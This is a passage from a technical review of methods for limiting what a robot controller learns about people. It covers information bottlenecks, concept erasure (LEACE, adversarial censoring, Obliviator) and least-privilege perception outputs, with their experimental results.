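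The approach was tested only in simulation. One model of a hopping robot normally uses four numbers to describe the robot's state at each landing. The method reduced these to one, and when the sensor model was wrong, the robot landed near its target more reliably than it did with a standard controller.

In *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks* (2020), Pacelli and Majumdar removed the need for a model by having the robot learn by trial and error. They compared training with the bottleneck to ordinary training of the same kind of controller.

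| Simulated task and conditions | Ordinary training | With bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a target beside lava, accurate sensor (average cost) | 31.0 | 36.2 |
| Same task, very noisy sensor | 172.4 | 37.4 |
| Catch a ball, training conditions (average miss) | 0.09 m | 0.18 m |
| Same task, heavy image noise | 1.87 m | 0.27 m |
| Lift a mug, training conditions (failure rate) | 10.7% | 9.4% |
| Same task, mug turned to any angle | 18.2% | 13.2% |
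| Same task, mug in a wider range of positions | 36.7% | 35.8% |

In the lava task, the ordinary controller drove straight to the target. The compressed one always drove into a wall on the side away from the lava, then moved back a fixed distance, so it hardly needed to know where it was. Similarly, a car that slows down near every pedestrian routinely takes longer but needs less information.

The mug results fit the theory well. A mug is nearly round, so its angle hardly affects the grip, and compression made the robot less sensitive to that angle. The mug's position does matter, and compression barely helped when the position changed. For ball catching, the bottleneck beat ordinary training on six of seven new backgrounds, but on one of those six it still missed the ball by an average of 1.2 metres.

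These gains do not verify the theorem. Training minimised a simplified version of the bound, using an estimate of mutual information that tends to be too low. Pacelli and Majumdar note that the bound needs an overestimate.

### A bottleneck that removed too much

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues compared several ways of restricting the visual input of their policy for robot arms. The policy has 48.9 million parameters, up to 163 times fewer than competing systems. They kept the part that generates movements fixed and varied the part that processes images and instructions. The main test was LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks in four suites, with 50 attempts per task.

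The policy succeeded in 97.0 percent of attempts with a pretrained DINOv2 backbone that continued to learn during robot training. Success fell to 78.1 percent when the same network started from random values, and to 77.2 percent when the pretrained backbone was kept fixed. A different network, ResNet-34, did better without pretraining, scoring 82.1 percent from a random start and 74.5 percent when pretrained on ImageNet. The large advantage therefore appeared with only one combination of network and pretraining, and the experiment cannot fully separate their effects.

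The backbone produces 256 tokens, or lists of numbers, for each camera view. A resampler condenses them into 48, with the information to keep selected based on the robot's instruction. Chen and colleagues compared this with passing on all 256 tokens, and tested both versions with and without a variational bottleneck. They also measured how much the visual tokens changed when the instruction changed but the picture stayed the same.

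| Visual input to the movement generator | Success, Goal suite | Success, all suites | Change in tokens with a new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 tokens | 55.8% | 83.2% | 5.4% |
| All 256 tokens with variational bottleneck | 33.6% | 77.8% | not reported |
| 48 tokens | 95.8% | 97.0% | 49.7% |
| 48 tokens with variational bottleneck | 33.0% | 75.9% | 13.6% |

In the Goal suite, all ten tasks start from the same scene, so the robot can identify the task only from the instruction. The resampler can select details of the cup for one instruction and of the drawer for another. Chen and colleagues explain that the variational penalty suppresses this selection because it pushes every token towards the same reference distribution, whatever the instruction. The fall from 49.7 to 13.6 percent supports this explanation.

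They say the penalty preserves information about which task to perform and loses only the detail needed to perform it. This fits the result with all 256 tokens, where a small classifier could still identify the Goal task from the visual tokens 99.9 percent of the time. With 48 tokens and the penalty, its accuracy was only 69.6 percent, so some information about the task itself was also lost. The researchers report only one penalty strength, 4 × 10⁻⁸, and one training run per version. The drop in success is far too large to be chance in the 500 test attempts, but another strength might have worked better.

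A further test showed that an input can be essential in one setting and slightly harmful in another. Removing the instruction cut success in the Goal suite from 95.8 to 9.2 percent, about what a robot would achieve by picking one of the ten tasks at random. On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 two-armed tasks in which the scene always identifies the task, removing the instruction raised success from 75.8 to 78.5 percent in the standard scenes.

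The 48-token limit helped the robot, but it restricts information only weakly. Each token has 768 numbers, so one view still yields 36,864 numbers, or about 590,000 bits at 16 bits each. A pedestrian's recorded sex takes only one bit. The limit may well have removed clutter, but it does not guarantee that any particular attribute is kept from the controller.

### Bottlenecks that helped

That same month, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) obtained much better results with a variational bottleneck in *IronMan*. Their robot policy uses a video-generating backbone. A component like the resampler condenses the backbone's features into 36 tokens of 32 numbers each, and the bottleneck's penalty applies to those tokens. They trained the policy on LIBERO and tested it on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera angle, lighting, background and other conditions.

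The policy succeeded in 73.4 percent of attempts with neither the penalty nor condensing, 73.2 percent with the penalty added directly to the video features, 74.3 percent with condensing alone, and 79.1 percent with both. Medium penalties worked best, as the theory predicts, because a weak penalty lets irrelevant detail through and a strong one removes what the robot needs. Adding the penalty to condensing raised success under sensor noise from 64.2 to 78.3 percent, but under new backgrounds only from 63.9 to 64.4 percent. Backgrounds are the most obvious irrelevant detail in these scenes, so the bottleneck did not remove everything the task didn't need.

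One likely reason Zhang's team succeeded where Chen's failed is that Chen's team tested under the same conditions as in training, where Pacelli and Majumdar also found that compression often lowers performance. However, IronMan also scored 97.8 percent on the ordinary Goal suite, so a variational bottleneck does not have to destroy instruction-specific detail. The order of the components cannot explain the difference between the two teams' results, because both applied the penalty after condensing the features.

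How the instruction reaches the movement generator may also matter. In IronMan it passes only through the compressed tokens, so training has to preserve the instruction's effect on those tokens. In Chen's policy the instruction also arrives separately, so the network can reduce the penalty by making the visual tokens less specific to the instruction. Neither team tested this explanation.

*StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the bottleneck idea to design a component rather than a penalty. The component measures which visual features vary together across the picture and weakens those that look like isolated noise. Under the most severe image corruption, it raised average success across the four LIBERO suites from 40 to 67 percent. On clean images, the model performed about equally well with and without it.

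Filtering also removed fine detail that robots need for precise movements, so Fu and colleagues added a second path that carries the visual features around the filter. The design makes the robot less sensitive to blur and noise, but it is unsuitable for restricting the controller's input because any personal attribute in the original features can still reach the controller through the second path.

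## Removing a named attribute from a representation

Like the privacy funnel, attribute removal (also called concept erasure) aims to remove one attribute, such as a pedestrian's sex, and keep the rest. But it can be used on real embeddings, for which nobody knows the exact probabilities. Engineers can either train the perception module to hide the attribute or edit the module's embeddings without changing the module.

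### Training an encoder against a reader

Adversarial censoring trains three networks together. An encoder E turns a picture x into an embedding z, a classifier C predicts the task label y from z, and a discriminator D tries to predict the sensitive attribute s from the same z. Song and Shmatikov give the objective as

min over E and C, max over D, of 𝔼[ γ ln p(s|z) − ln p(y|z) ]

where 𝔼 averages over the training pictures. The algorithm adjusts D to predict s better, which raises the first term. It also adjusts E and C to lower the whole expression, so that C predicts the task well and D predicts the attribute badly. The weight γ sets how much hiding the attribute counts.

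If D could be any function, the highest average of ln p(s|z) it could reach would be −H(S|Z), where H(S|Z) is the uncertainty about the attribute that remains once z is known. This maximum equals I(S;Z) − H(S), and H(S) is fixed, so the encoder would in effect minimise γI(S;Z). But a real discriminator has limited size and training, so the encoder only has to make that one network predict the attribute poorly. It can do this by encoding the attribute in a form that D decodes badly instead of removing it.

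Song and Shmatikov tested for this by censoring the last layer of several small networks and training a new probe, with the same design as the discriminator, on the censored embeddings. They then tried to recover the attribute by training a separate, uncensored network to predict it. They trained a one-layer network T to map each censored embedding z to the uncensored network's embedding z′ of the same picture, minimising ‖T(z) − z′‖². A probe then read the attribute from T(z).

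| Attribute (main task) | Guessing | Uncensored | Censored | After recovery | Main-task accuracy, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (gender from a face) | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 59.4% | −0.2 |
| Identity (gender from a face) | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% | 40.4% | −0.9 |
| Type of scene (indoors or outdoors) | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 19.7% | −0.6 |
| Whether two heads are from one photograph (identity) | 68.5% | 88.0% | 70.0% | not reported | −25.3 |

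For race, censoring removed 8.9 of the probe's 19.7 points above guessing, and recovery restored 6.1 of them. T receives only the censored embedding when it processes a new picture, so by the data-processing inequality that embedding must still have contained information about race. For identity, recovery reached 40.4 percent, more than the plain probe achieved on uncensored embeddings, so the recovery method is better than that probe at extracting information. This may also explain some of its gain on race.

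Song and Shmatikov also tried adding a penalty λI(Z;S) to the information bottleneck, and this version held up better. Accuracy in predicting race fell to 53.3 percent and rose only to 54.3 after recovery, while main-task accuracy dropped 2.2 points. Accuracy in predicting scene type fell to 2.3 percent and rose to 3.1 after recovery, while main-task accuracy dropped 1.6 points. They conclude that censoring cannot suppress overlearned attributes. This conclusion seems too strong for the scene result but fits the photograph test well, where this version cut main-task accuracy from 77.3 to 29.6 percent and the probe was still right 82.0 percent of the time.

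Stronger censoring didn't reliably help. When the attribute was identity, raising γ hurt performance on the main task while the probe's accuracy fell slightly or stayed the same. When it was race, raising γ made the probe more accurate, perhaps because the discriminator dominated training.

Censoring only the last layer also leaves the earlier layers available to anyone who has the network. When Song and Shmatikov censored one of the first three layers at γ = 1, performance on the main task dropped sharply, and for two of the three layers it fell to chance. Censoring the first layer at γ = 0.5 reduced main-task performance by only 1.7 points, and a network reused to recognise identity then had almost no advantage over one trained from scratch. So censoring can work, but the right strength is hard to find, and a probe's failure to recover the attribute is poor evidence that the strength is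 right.

### Deleting the direction that separates two groups

Projection edits finished embeddings and needs no retraining. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and that children's embeddings average (4, 5) and adults' average (1, 1). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction that separates the groups is u = (0.6, 0.8). To delete it, engineers multiply every embedding by

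P = I − uuᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and uuᵀ picks out the part of an embedding that lies along u. Here P has the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). It sends both averages to the same point, (0.16, −0.12).

The method also deletes everything else that varies along u. If the embedding also encoded a pedestrian's distance from the kerb partly along u, the controller would lose some of that information. This is a heavy loss for an embedding of two numbers, but one with several hundred has many directions left.

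When there are more than two groups, the formula becomes P = I − UUᵀ, where U has one column for each direction to delete.

### What LEACE guarantees

A linear reader computes a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that linear readers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average embedding.

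One half of the proof shows that no linear reader can beat a constant guess if children and adults have the same average embedding. Suppose the reader computes η(x) = b + Wx and its loss is convex, as the usual training losses are. By Jensen's inequality, its average loss on children is at least its loss at the children's average embedding, and the same holds for adults. If the two averages are equal, the reader gives the same output for both, so always giving that output would do at least as well. The other half shows that if the averages differ, some linear reader does beat a constant guess.

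Many edits make the averages equal, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the embeddings least. For two groups it reduces to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference between the group averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the embedding's numbers vary together. Like the simple projection, LEACE moves each embedding along δ. It uses Σ to decide how far, relying less on numbers that vary a lot for other reasons.

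In the example, suppose the two groups are equally common and that within each group the first number has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 16. If the simple projection is used and the overall average added back, the mean squared change to the embeddings is 16.85. LEACE makes the two groups' averages equal with a mean squared change of 8.75, about half as much.

The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear readers. Suppose the only number left after removal is −2 or 2 for children and −1 or 1 for adults. Both groups average zero, so a linear reader learns nothing, but the rule "further than 1.5 from zero" picks out every child. A planner like DrivoR passes its embedding through several nonlinear layers, which could learn such a rule. Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE at every layer of a language model so that a later layer cannot make the attribute linearly readable again.

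The guarantee also covers only the data used to calculate the averages. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that a linear probe trained on those data can do no better than chance, by construction, so an auditor learns nothing from its failure and needs new pictures.

### Projecting out identity

Identity is harder to project out than sex because each person is a separate group. George and colleagues computed an average embedding for each of 320 people, subtracted the overall average, and found the directions along which the people's averages differed most. They deleted the top 192 directions, or the top 256 for DINOv2. For CLIP, this removed 192 of 512 directions.

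The general-purpose models lost little accuracy on ImageNet after projection. George and colleagues classified each picture by its nearest neighbours among the embeddings, and DINOv2 kept 100.1 percent of its original accuracy, CLIP 98.3 percent and DINOv3 97.3 percent. SSCD kept only 85.4 percent, but it was built to find copied images, and on that task it kept 95.0 percent. LEACE gave almost the same figures.

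The privacy results are less impressive than the paper's abstract, which says that the projection "drives linear access to near-chance". These are the true accept rates on CelebA-20 at a target false accept rate of 0.01 percent, with a linear probe:

| | Before projection | Projection fitted on CelebA-20 | Projection fitted on VGGFace2-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 16.4–19.8% | 11.9–15.4% | 10.2–10.9% |
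| DINOv2 | 4.5–5.7% | 3.5–4.4% | 3.7–4.2% |
| DINOv3 | 4.5–6.8% | 2.1–2.8% | 1.9–2.5% |
| SSCD | 6.6–9.8% | 3.6–4.4% | 3.4–4.5% |

CLIP still scored more than 1,000 times as high as guessing would, and DINOv2 hardly improved. George and colleagues chose how many directions to delete by setting a target rate, for example 5 percent, and CLIP stayed far above that. The projection did much better on VGGFace2-20 when they fitted it on the same collection, with every model at 2.7 percent or less. But when they fitted it on CelebA-20 and gave the probe one picture per person, CLIP's rate on VGGFace2-20 rose from 3.5 to 13.0 percent.

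These rates are as unstable as the ones before projection. In a separate experiment on CelebA-20, a projection fitted on 320 people lowered CLIP's rate from 7.3 to 3.5 percent. Fitting it on 640 people raised the rate to 6.7 percent, and fitting it on 2,000 lowered it to 1.5 percent. The other three models showed no such improvement with more people. More people should help, because a projection removes the directions in which the people it was fitted on differ, and strangers may differ in other directions.

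Before projection, the non-linear probe was more accurate than the linear probe on CLIP embeddings. After projection, it scored only 0.5 to 1.8 percent on CelebA-20, compared with 11.9 to 15.4 percent for the linear probe. A more flexible probe can imitate a linear one, so it should not do much worse. Most likely, it trained badly on the edited embeddings. George and colleagues say that this test does not guarantee protection against non-linear probes.

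### When the attribute is linked to the task

LEACE equalises the groups' overall averages, which may be the wrong thing to equalise if the attribute is correlated with the task. He and colleagues proved this for linear readers, and the pedestrian example from the discussion of bottlenecks shows why. In that example, half of the children and a fifth of the adults step into the road. Let m₁ be the average embedding of pedestrians who step out and m₀ the average for those who stay on the pavement.

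Suppose a linear reader can't distinguish children from adults among pedestrians who behave alike. Both age groups then have the same average representation, m₁ when they step out and m₀ when they stay. If half of the children and a fifth of the adults step out, the overall average is 0.5m₁ + 0.5m₀ for children and 0.2m₁ + 0.8m₀ for adults. LEACE requires the difference, 0.3(m₁ − m₀), to be zero, so m₁ must equal m₀ and no linear reader can predict who will step out. An eraser that equalises the overall averages must therefore either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave age readable among pedestrians who behave alike.

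He and colleagues tested four vision models on 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, treating one attribute of each pair as the task and the other as sensitive. After they applied LEACE, the sensitive attribute was still readable among pictures with the same task label in all four models. The usual audit, which ignores the task label, understated how readable it was, especially when the two attributes were more strongly linked.

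They also studied chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube. An attack on the edited embeddings did worse at predicting the tube than guessing from the diagnosis, so an auditor might have concluded that the embeddings revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis. However, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

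TC-LEACE, an alternative to LEACE, equalises the averages separately for each task label. On the X-rays it recovered most of the task accuracy that LEACE had lost, with about the same leakage among patients with the same diagnosis. It does not hide what the task label reveals about the attribute. In the pedestrian example, someone who knows only who stepped out and ranks those people as likelier to be children will rank a random child above a random adult 65 percent of the time, counting ties as half. TC-LEACE also needs training examples labelled for both the task and the attribute.

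### How much a perfect eraser can keep

A perfect eraser would defeat every reader, linear or not. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), by researchers at the University of North Carolina and Google, sets out how much other information it could keep. Let X be the original embedding, A the attribute and Z the edited embedding, which the eraser computes from X alone. If I(Z;A) = 0, then

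I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|A).

This follows from the identity I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A) − I(Z;A|X). The first term on the right is zero because removal is perfect, and the last is zero because Z depends on A only through X. So I(Z;X) equals I(Z;X|A), which cannot exceed H(X|A), the uncertainty about the embedding once the attribute is known.

The paper's example has four equally likely embeddings, x₁ and x₂ for one group and x₃ and x₄ for the other. Each embedding carries two bits, one of which gives the group. The eraser maps x₁ and x₃ to one output and x₂ and x₄ to another. The output contains no information about the group and keeps the other bit, which is the most information about the embedding it can keep under that constraint.

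This pairing works because the two groups have matching probabilities. Groups with unequal probabilities can also reach the limit if the eraser uses some randomness. The paper's claim that they cannot is true only if the eraser always gives the same output for the same embedding. The three-message scheme for hiding pedestrians' ages used some randomness and kept 0.750 bits, exactly H(X|A), although children and adults step out at different rates.

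A record of a person's sex contains at most one bit, so the limit, H(X|A), is at most one bit less than the full information in the embedding, which may be thousands of bits. In principle, then, an eraser could remove sex perfectly and keep nearly everything else. However, that one bit might matter a great deal to the task, and the limit does not provide a way to find the eraser.

Finding this eraser is difficult for camera embeddings. The theory assumes that there is a finite list of possible embeddings, that each belongs to only one group, and that the probability of each is known. For real embeddings, the researchers had to estimate these probabilities from samples, and they tested on text embeddings. The eraser also has to recognise the attribute to hide it, just as the module with three messages had to determine age.

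### The cost of defeating non-linear readers

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tried to get close to perfect removal in practice. Their method, Obliviator, measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). This criterion searches for smooth functions f of the embedding and g of the attribute such that f(Z) and g(A) rise and fall together, and adds up the squared strength of all such links. With a suitable family of functions, HSIC is zero only if Z and A are independent. Leaving out some weights and extra terms, Obliviator trains an encoder to minimise

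HSIC(Z, A) − HSIC(Z, Y)

where Y is the task label. After each round of training, a second step rewrites the embedding in terms of functions that have no measured link to the attribute and strong links to the task, which makes the next round easier. The process repeats until probes do no better than guessing. Without task labels, Obliviator tries to preserve the original embedding instead.

Akbari and colleagues removed gender from language-model embeddings of short biographies, and race from embeddings of tweets. They labelled race by dialect, as African-American or Standard American English. After older methods, including some designed for non-linear readers, the attribute could still be predicted 8 to 14 percentage points more accurately than by guessing, while Obliviator reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. On one set of tweets, removal also narrowed the gap between the two groups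 in how often a later classifier predicted that a tweet mentioned another user, from 21.9 to 0.6 percentage points.

How much removing the attribute reduced task accuracy depended heavily on the data. In one experiment, Akbari and colleagues varied how closely race was linked to the task of telling happy tweets from sad ones. In the most skewed version, 80 percent of the happy tweets and 20 percent of the sad ones were in African-American English. The table gives the accuracy on this task as removal proceeded.

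| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Before removal | Probe reads race with 65% accuracy | Probe reads race with 55% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

With balanced data, removing race lowered accuracy by less than one point. With the most skewed data, it lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, leaving the classifier only a little better than chance. Some of this loss may be unavoidable. If the test tweets were skewed in the same way, Zhao and Gordon's bound would limit any predictor that is independent of race to about 70 percent accuracy. Akbari and colleagues attribute the loss to the skewed sample, which exaggerates the real link between race and mood. If they are right, engineers who fit an eraser on recordings where nearly every child runs into the road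 will remove more useful information than they need to.

Their work also shows that a probe can easily miss an attribute that is still in the representation. After they trained a simpler eraser, neural-network probes did no better than guessing, but a support vector machine was right about 80 percent of the time on the same embeddings. When they rewrote those embeddings with Obliviator's second step, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine had. For their main results, they therefore ran ten probes of two types and reported the most accurate.

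There is no proof that Obliviator finds the best trade-off, or that a stronger probe would fail. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) takes a different approach to non-linear readers, using a projection meant to match the groups' whole distributions, not only their averages. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai and Ravfogel (2026) prove that a type of autoencoder removes an attribute completely if it rebuilds the original embedding perfectly and its code is independent of the attribute. They also report a better trade-off than competing methods on several language models, without using task labels.

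None of these experiments removed an attribute from a driving controller's embedding. In a street scene, unlike in a portrait or a tweet, one embedding may cover a child, two adults and a cyclist, so it has no single "age" label. Engineers would first have to separate the people or decide whose age the label describes.

### Attributes that nobody listed

Every method here needs a list of attributes to remove and labelled examples of each. To remove race from its robots' embeddings, the delivery company would have to collect pictures of people and record their race. To remove identity with George and colleagues' projection, it would need many pictures of each of several hundred known people. Akbari and colleagues note that the definition of an attribute can vary between cultures. Another model could supply the labels, but they did not test how much labelling mistakes would weaken the removal.

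The examples must also cover every value of the attribute. Song and Shmatikov's probes could predict race from the representations of gender classifiers trained on faces of only one race. Adversarial censoring could not have prevented this, because a discriminator trained on those faces would have had no racial differences to learn from.

Removing one attribute does not ensure that others are removed. LEACE makes the smallest change that stops linear models from detecting the named attribute, so it preserves as much other information as possible. A company that removed age, sex and skin tone might still have embeddings that show who wears a headscarf, is pregnant or walks with a limp, and it would have no reason to check for these attributes unless someone had thought to list them.

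## Passing on only task-specific outputs

Attribute removal takes a list of attributes out of everything a backbone computes. Engineers can instead list what the controller may receive and withhold everything else. An attribute that nobody thought to list, such as a person's limp, then stays inside the perception module unless a permitted field reveals it.

This approach applies the computer security principle of least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should have the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". For example, an airline might let its booking agents make and cancel reservations but not print the passenger list. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend refusing access by default, because a program that lacks a permission it needs will fail and somebody will notice, whereas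 a missing prohibition breaks nothing and can go unnoticed for years.

In perception, the principle requires a trusted module that processes the full scene and gives each consumer a separate output. The controller, the company's logs and a remote operator might each receive different fields.

### Darkly and recognizers

Two research teams built such systems for cameras in 2013. *A Scanner Darkly*, by Jana, Narayanan and Shmatikov, describes Darkly, a layer of software between a camera and the apps that use it. A trusted server keeps the picture and gives the app only a reference to it. The app cannot open the picture, but it can pass the reference to functions in OpenCV, a popular computer-vision library, and the server runs those functions on the picture.

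If an app needs a result, Darkly releases a reduced version of it. A robot dog that chases a ball receives the ball's location. A security app receives the outlines of objects and can have the server save the actual picture to the owner's storage, but the app can't access the picture. A face-recognition app receives only a match or no-match result.

The team tested 20 existing apps, and 18 ran without changes to their code. Five of the 20 received no information about the picture. Most worked as well as before even at the strongest privacy setting, but a QR-code reader worked only at the weakest.

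Apps that need their own calculations can run them inside the server, which returns one 32-bit number per run. This is far less data than a picture, but fewer than 14 bits are enough to pick one person out of 10,000, and the prototype did not limit the number of runs. Jana and his co-authors also left open what an app can infer from permitted outputs. Outlines, for instance, still show gestures and how close together people stand.

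In *Enabling Fine-Grained Permissions for Augmented Reality Applications With Recognizers*, Jana, Molnar and colleagues propose that the operating system process sensor data using components called recognizers. Each recognizer finds one kind of object, such as a face or a body's pose, and passes only that to the application. Users grant permission for each recognizer separately, so a dance game can get the player's pose without receiving images of the living room.

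Researchers reviewed 87 apps for Microsoft's Kinect camera and judged that four recognizers, for body pose, hand position, voice commands and a blurred image of the player, would be enough for 89.65 percent of them. No app needed continuous raw video. The researchers based these judgements on what the apps do and did not run all 87 on the new recognizer system.

A recognizer can also leak information by mistake. If a face recognizer mistakes part of a whiteboard for a face, the app receives a picture of the whiteboard. In the team's tests, a face detector falsely detected faces at a rate of 10.6 percent on one set of pictures of objects.

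Neither design quickly became standard. In The Alcalde's *Who Will Watch the Watchers?* (2014), Shmatikov expected developers to adopt Darkly's approach widely, while Jana said that most companies had no incentive to fix privacy problems unless forced to. Jana's doubts look better founded. Kim, Goutam and colleagues, who later developed a permission system called Erebus, examined 17 augmented-reality systems and 45 popular apps and found that apps still often had much more access to sensor data than they needed.

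### A minimal output for one pedestrian

For the delivery robot, a minimal output about a pedestrian might have seven fields:

| Field | Example | Why the robot needs it | What it still reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Pedestrian | To predict how the object can move | That someone was there |
| Temporary number | 17 | To follow the same person between frames | The person's route while the number lasts |
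| Position | 6.0 m ahead, 0.5 m to the right | To keep clear | With the robot's location and the time, which door someone came out of |
| Ground area | 0.6 by 0.4 m | To leave enough room | A pushchair, wheelchair or walking frame |
| Height | 1.75 m | To allow for children | Age, and to some extent sex |
| Velocity | 1.3 m/s towards the kerb | To predict the next position | Age and mobility, from walking speed |
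| Position error | ± 0.2 m | To set a safety margin | Anything that makes a person harder to detect |

The output leaves out skin tone, clothing and the face, but the controller may still treat people differently because height and walking speed are proxies for age. If the detector is less certain about people in dark clothes, the position error is also a proxy for clothing.

Height is the easiest field to remove, because a robot that always leaves enough room in case someone runs out does not need it. If the robot needs to treat children differently, the module could report only whether someone is shorter than 1.4 metres, which takes one bit. This would still single out most young children, as well as some short adults.

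The module could also replace all seven fields with a map of the ground that the robot must avoid for the next two seconds. The controller would then receive no heights or speeds. But if the module marked a wider area around children, the size of the area would be a clue to a person's age.

### What a useful output has to reveal

Even the narrowest output reveals whatever one can infer from the answer to the task. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) calls this the task's fundamental leakage. In the earlier example, children step into the road more often than adults, so knowing whether someone steps out always reveals a little about their age.

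They then ask whether an output can reveal nothing more than that. Let Y be the true answer, Z the output and S any other attribute. Write Ŝ(Y) for the best guess of S from the answer alone, and Ŝ(Z,Y) for the best guess from both. An output satisfies their version of least privilege at level γ if, for every attribute S,

Pr(S = Ŝ(Z,Y)) / Pr(S = Ŝ(Y)) ≤ 2^γ.

At γ = 0, the output is no help to someone who already knows the answer.

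Stadler and colleagues prove that a useful output cannot reach γ = 0 if no picture completely rules out any answer. Suppose 23 percent of pedestrians step out, so always predicting "stay" is right 77 percent of the time, while predictions from the robot's output are right 92 percent of the time, or 1.19 times as often. The theorem implies that, for some attribute, an observer who has both the output and the true answer must guess correctly at least about 1.19 times as often as one who has only the true answer.

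This happens because the outcome does not show how the pedestrian looked beforehand. Someone can lean towards the road and then stay put, but the output "likely to step out" still reflects the leaning. If the picture always determined the answer, the module could send the answer alone and reveal nothing else. The theorem is therefore more relevant to predictions than to measurements such as distance, which good sensors determine almost exactly.

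The result rules out any promise that a useful output will reveal "nothing else", but it does not show that the extra information is sensitive. The attribute could be the leaning itself, and an output might still hide age or sex well.

Stadler and colleagues used about 13,000 face photographs with 12 labels, such as "smiling" and "attractive", on which people can disagree. They trained a network to predict one label and had an attacker guess the others from the network's last layer and the true label. For every task, the attacker's accuracy on at least one other label improved by a larger factor than the network's accuracy on its own task. Learning to detect smiles, for instance, made it easier to guess whether someone was white. When they trained the network to hide the attribute that leaked most, another leaked more. But these outputs were embeddings, so the experiments are weaker evidence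 about a short list of named fields.

### Three robot tasks in simulated homes

Xu and Ayday (2026), in *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely*, measured what an attacker can learn from narrower outputs. They studied household robots that interpret a home locally and send limited data to other software, such as a planner in the cloud. The attacker receives all of this data and knows its format, but never sees the camera images.

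Xu and Ayday used 120 simulated household scenes covering four types of room. One attack guessed the type of room, and another guessed whether the home contained privacy-sensitive objects. They trained the attacks on 80 scenes, chose the best versions using another 20, and tested those on the last 20. They scored both attacks with macro-F1, which gives every category equal weight and equals 1 if all guesses are right.

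A third attack tried to match an output to the right scene. The researchers copied the output from one of the 20 test scenes, dropped 30 percent of certain features from the copy, added 10 percent noise to its numbers, and had the attack find the original among the 20 outputs. This is much easier than recognising a home on a later visit, when the furniture may have moved and the robot has made a new map.

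For navigation, they compared three maps of the free floor space. The first kept exact positions and distances. The second kept the shape but removed the absolute position and scale, and the third was a graph of which points connect to which. With each map, the planner succeeded in all 1,000 trials, and its routes were equally efficient. The maps differed considerably in what they revealed:

| Map | Matched to the right scene | Room type (macro-F1) | Private objects (macro-F1) | Matched, second set of homes |
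|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 97.0% | 0.736 | 0.928 | 100.0% |
| Rescaled | 53.2% | 0.479 | 0.412 | 57.3% |
| Graph only | 78.2% | 0.558 | 0.567 | 49.7% |
| Guessing | 5.0% | 0.100 | 0.444 | 5.0% |

An attack that used only part of the exact map scored 0.405 for private objects, slightly worse than guessing. A stronger attack that used more of the same map scored 0.928. A company that had tried only the weaker attack might have concluded that the map was safe.

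The second task was to check whether the robot would hit anything. Xu and Ayday replaced each object with an unlabelled box, and an attack still guessed what the objects were with a macro-F1 of 0.704. When they rounded the boxes' positions and sizes to one decimal place, the attack's score fell to 0.556, but the score for detecting collisions also fell, from 1.000 to 0.950. The attacks identified the type of room perfectly with or without rounding.

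In the third task, the robot had to go to a particular object. Sending the object's label revealed its category every time, for a score of 1.000. Sending only the region where the object stood cut the score to 0.077, compared with about 0.005 for guessing. The robot succeeded in 99.5 percent of attempts either way, because the local software had already determined which object to look for.

However, the region hid only the target's category. The planner still needed a map of the surroundings, and the attacks that used this map scored 0.644 at inferring the room type and 0.913 at inferring the presence of private objects. Xu and Ayday tried five ways of referring to the target, and these scores were the same for all of them. Similarly, removing a "child" label from the delivery robot's output would not hide the pedestrian's route.

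### Why more abstraction did not always mean more privacy

In the first set of scenes, the graph scored higher than the rescaled map on all three attacks. This is surprising because anyone with the rescaled map can produce the graph by deleting the coordinates and keeping the connections, so by the data-processing inequality the graph cannot contain more information about the home.

The scores measure how much information particular attacks extracted, which may be less than the output contains. An attacker with the rescaled map could convert it into a graph and run the graph attack, so the map reveals at least as much about room type and private objects as the graph does, despite its lower scores. In general, an output leaks at least as much as anything someone can compute from it.

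The matching scores also depend on how the researchers disturbed the copies. Noise may spoil a map's coordinates while leaving the number of points and connections in a graph almost unchanged. This might explain the graph's higher score, but Xu and Ayday did not test whether it does.

A repeat of the navigation test used a second set of 120 simulated homes, this time complete houses that could have several rooms. The exact map was again the easiest to match, but the rescaled map and the graph switched places. Their 95 percent intervals overlap (50.5 to 65.2 percent for the rescaled map and 41.8 to 57.5 percent for the graph), so the switch could be chance, but a ranking from one set of homes still can't be relied on to hold in another.

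Some information also remains because the task needs it. A box the size of a fridge is probably a fridge, even without the label. In a simpler simulation, Xu and Ayday gave each type of object fixed dimensions, and every object's category could be inferred from its box. Rounding the dimensions makes them less distinctive, but it also makes the robot worse at avoiding collisions.

### Restricting the sensor instead

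Engineers can also restrict what the perception module itself receives. This gives stronger protection, because nobody has to trust the module to withhold information. If a camera never records skin tone, no later component can recover it, and it won't appear in the company's logs. But every use of the sensor loses that information, including emergency braking.

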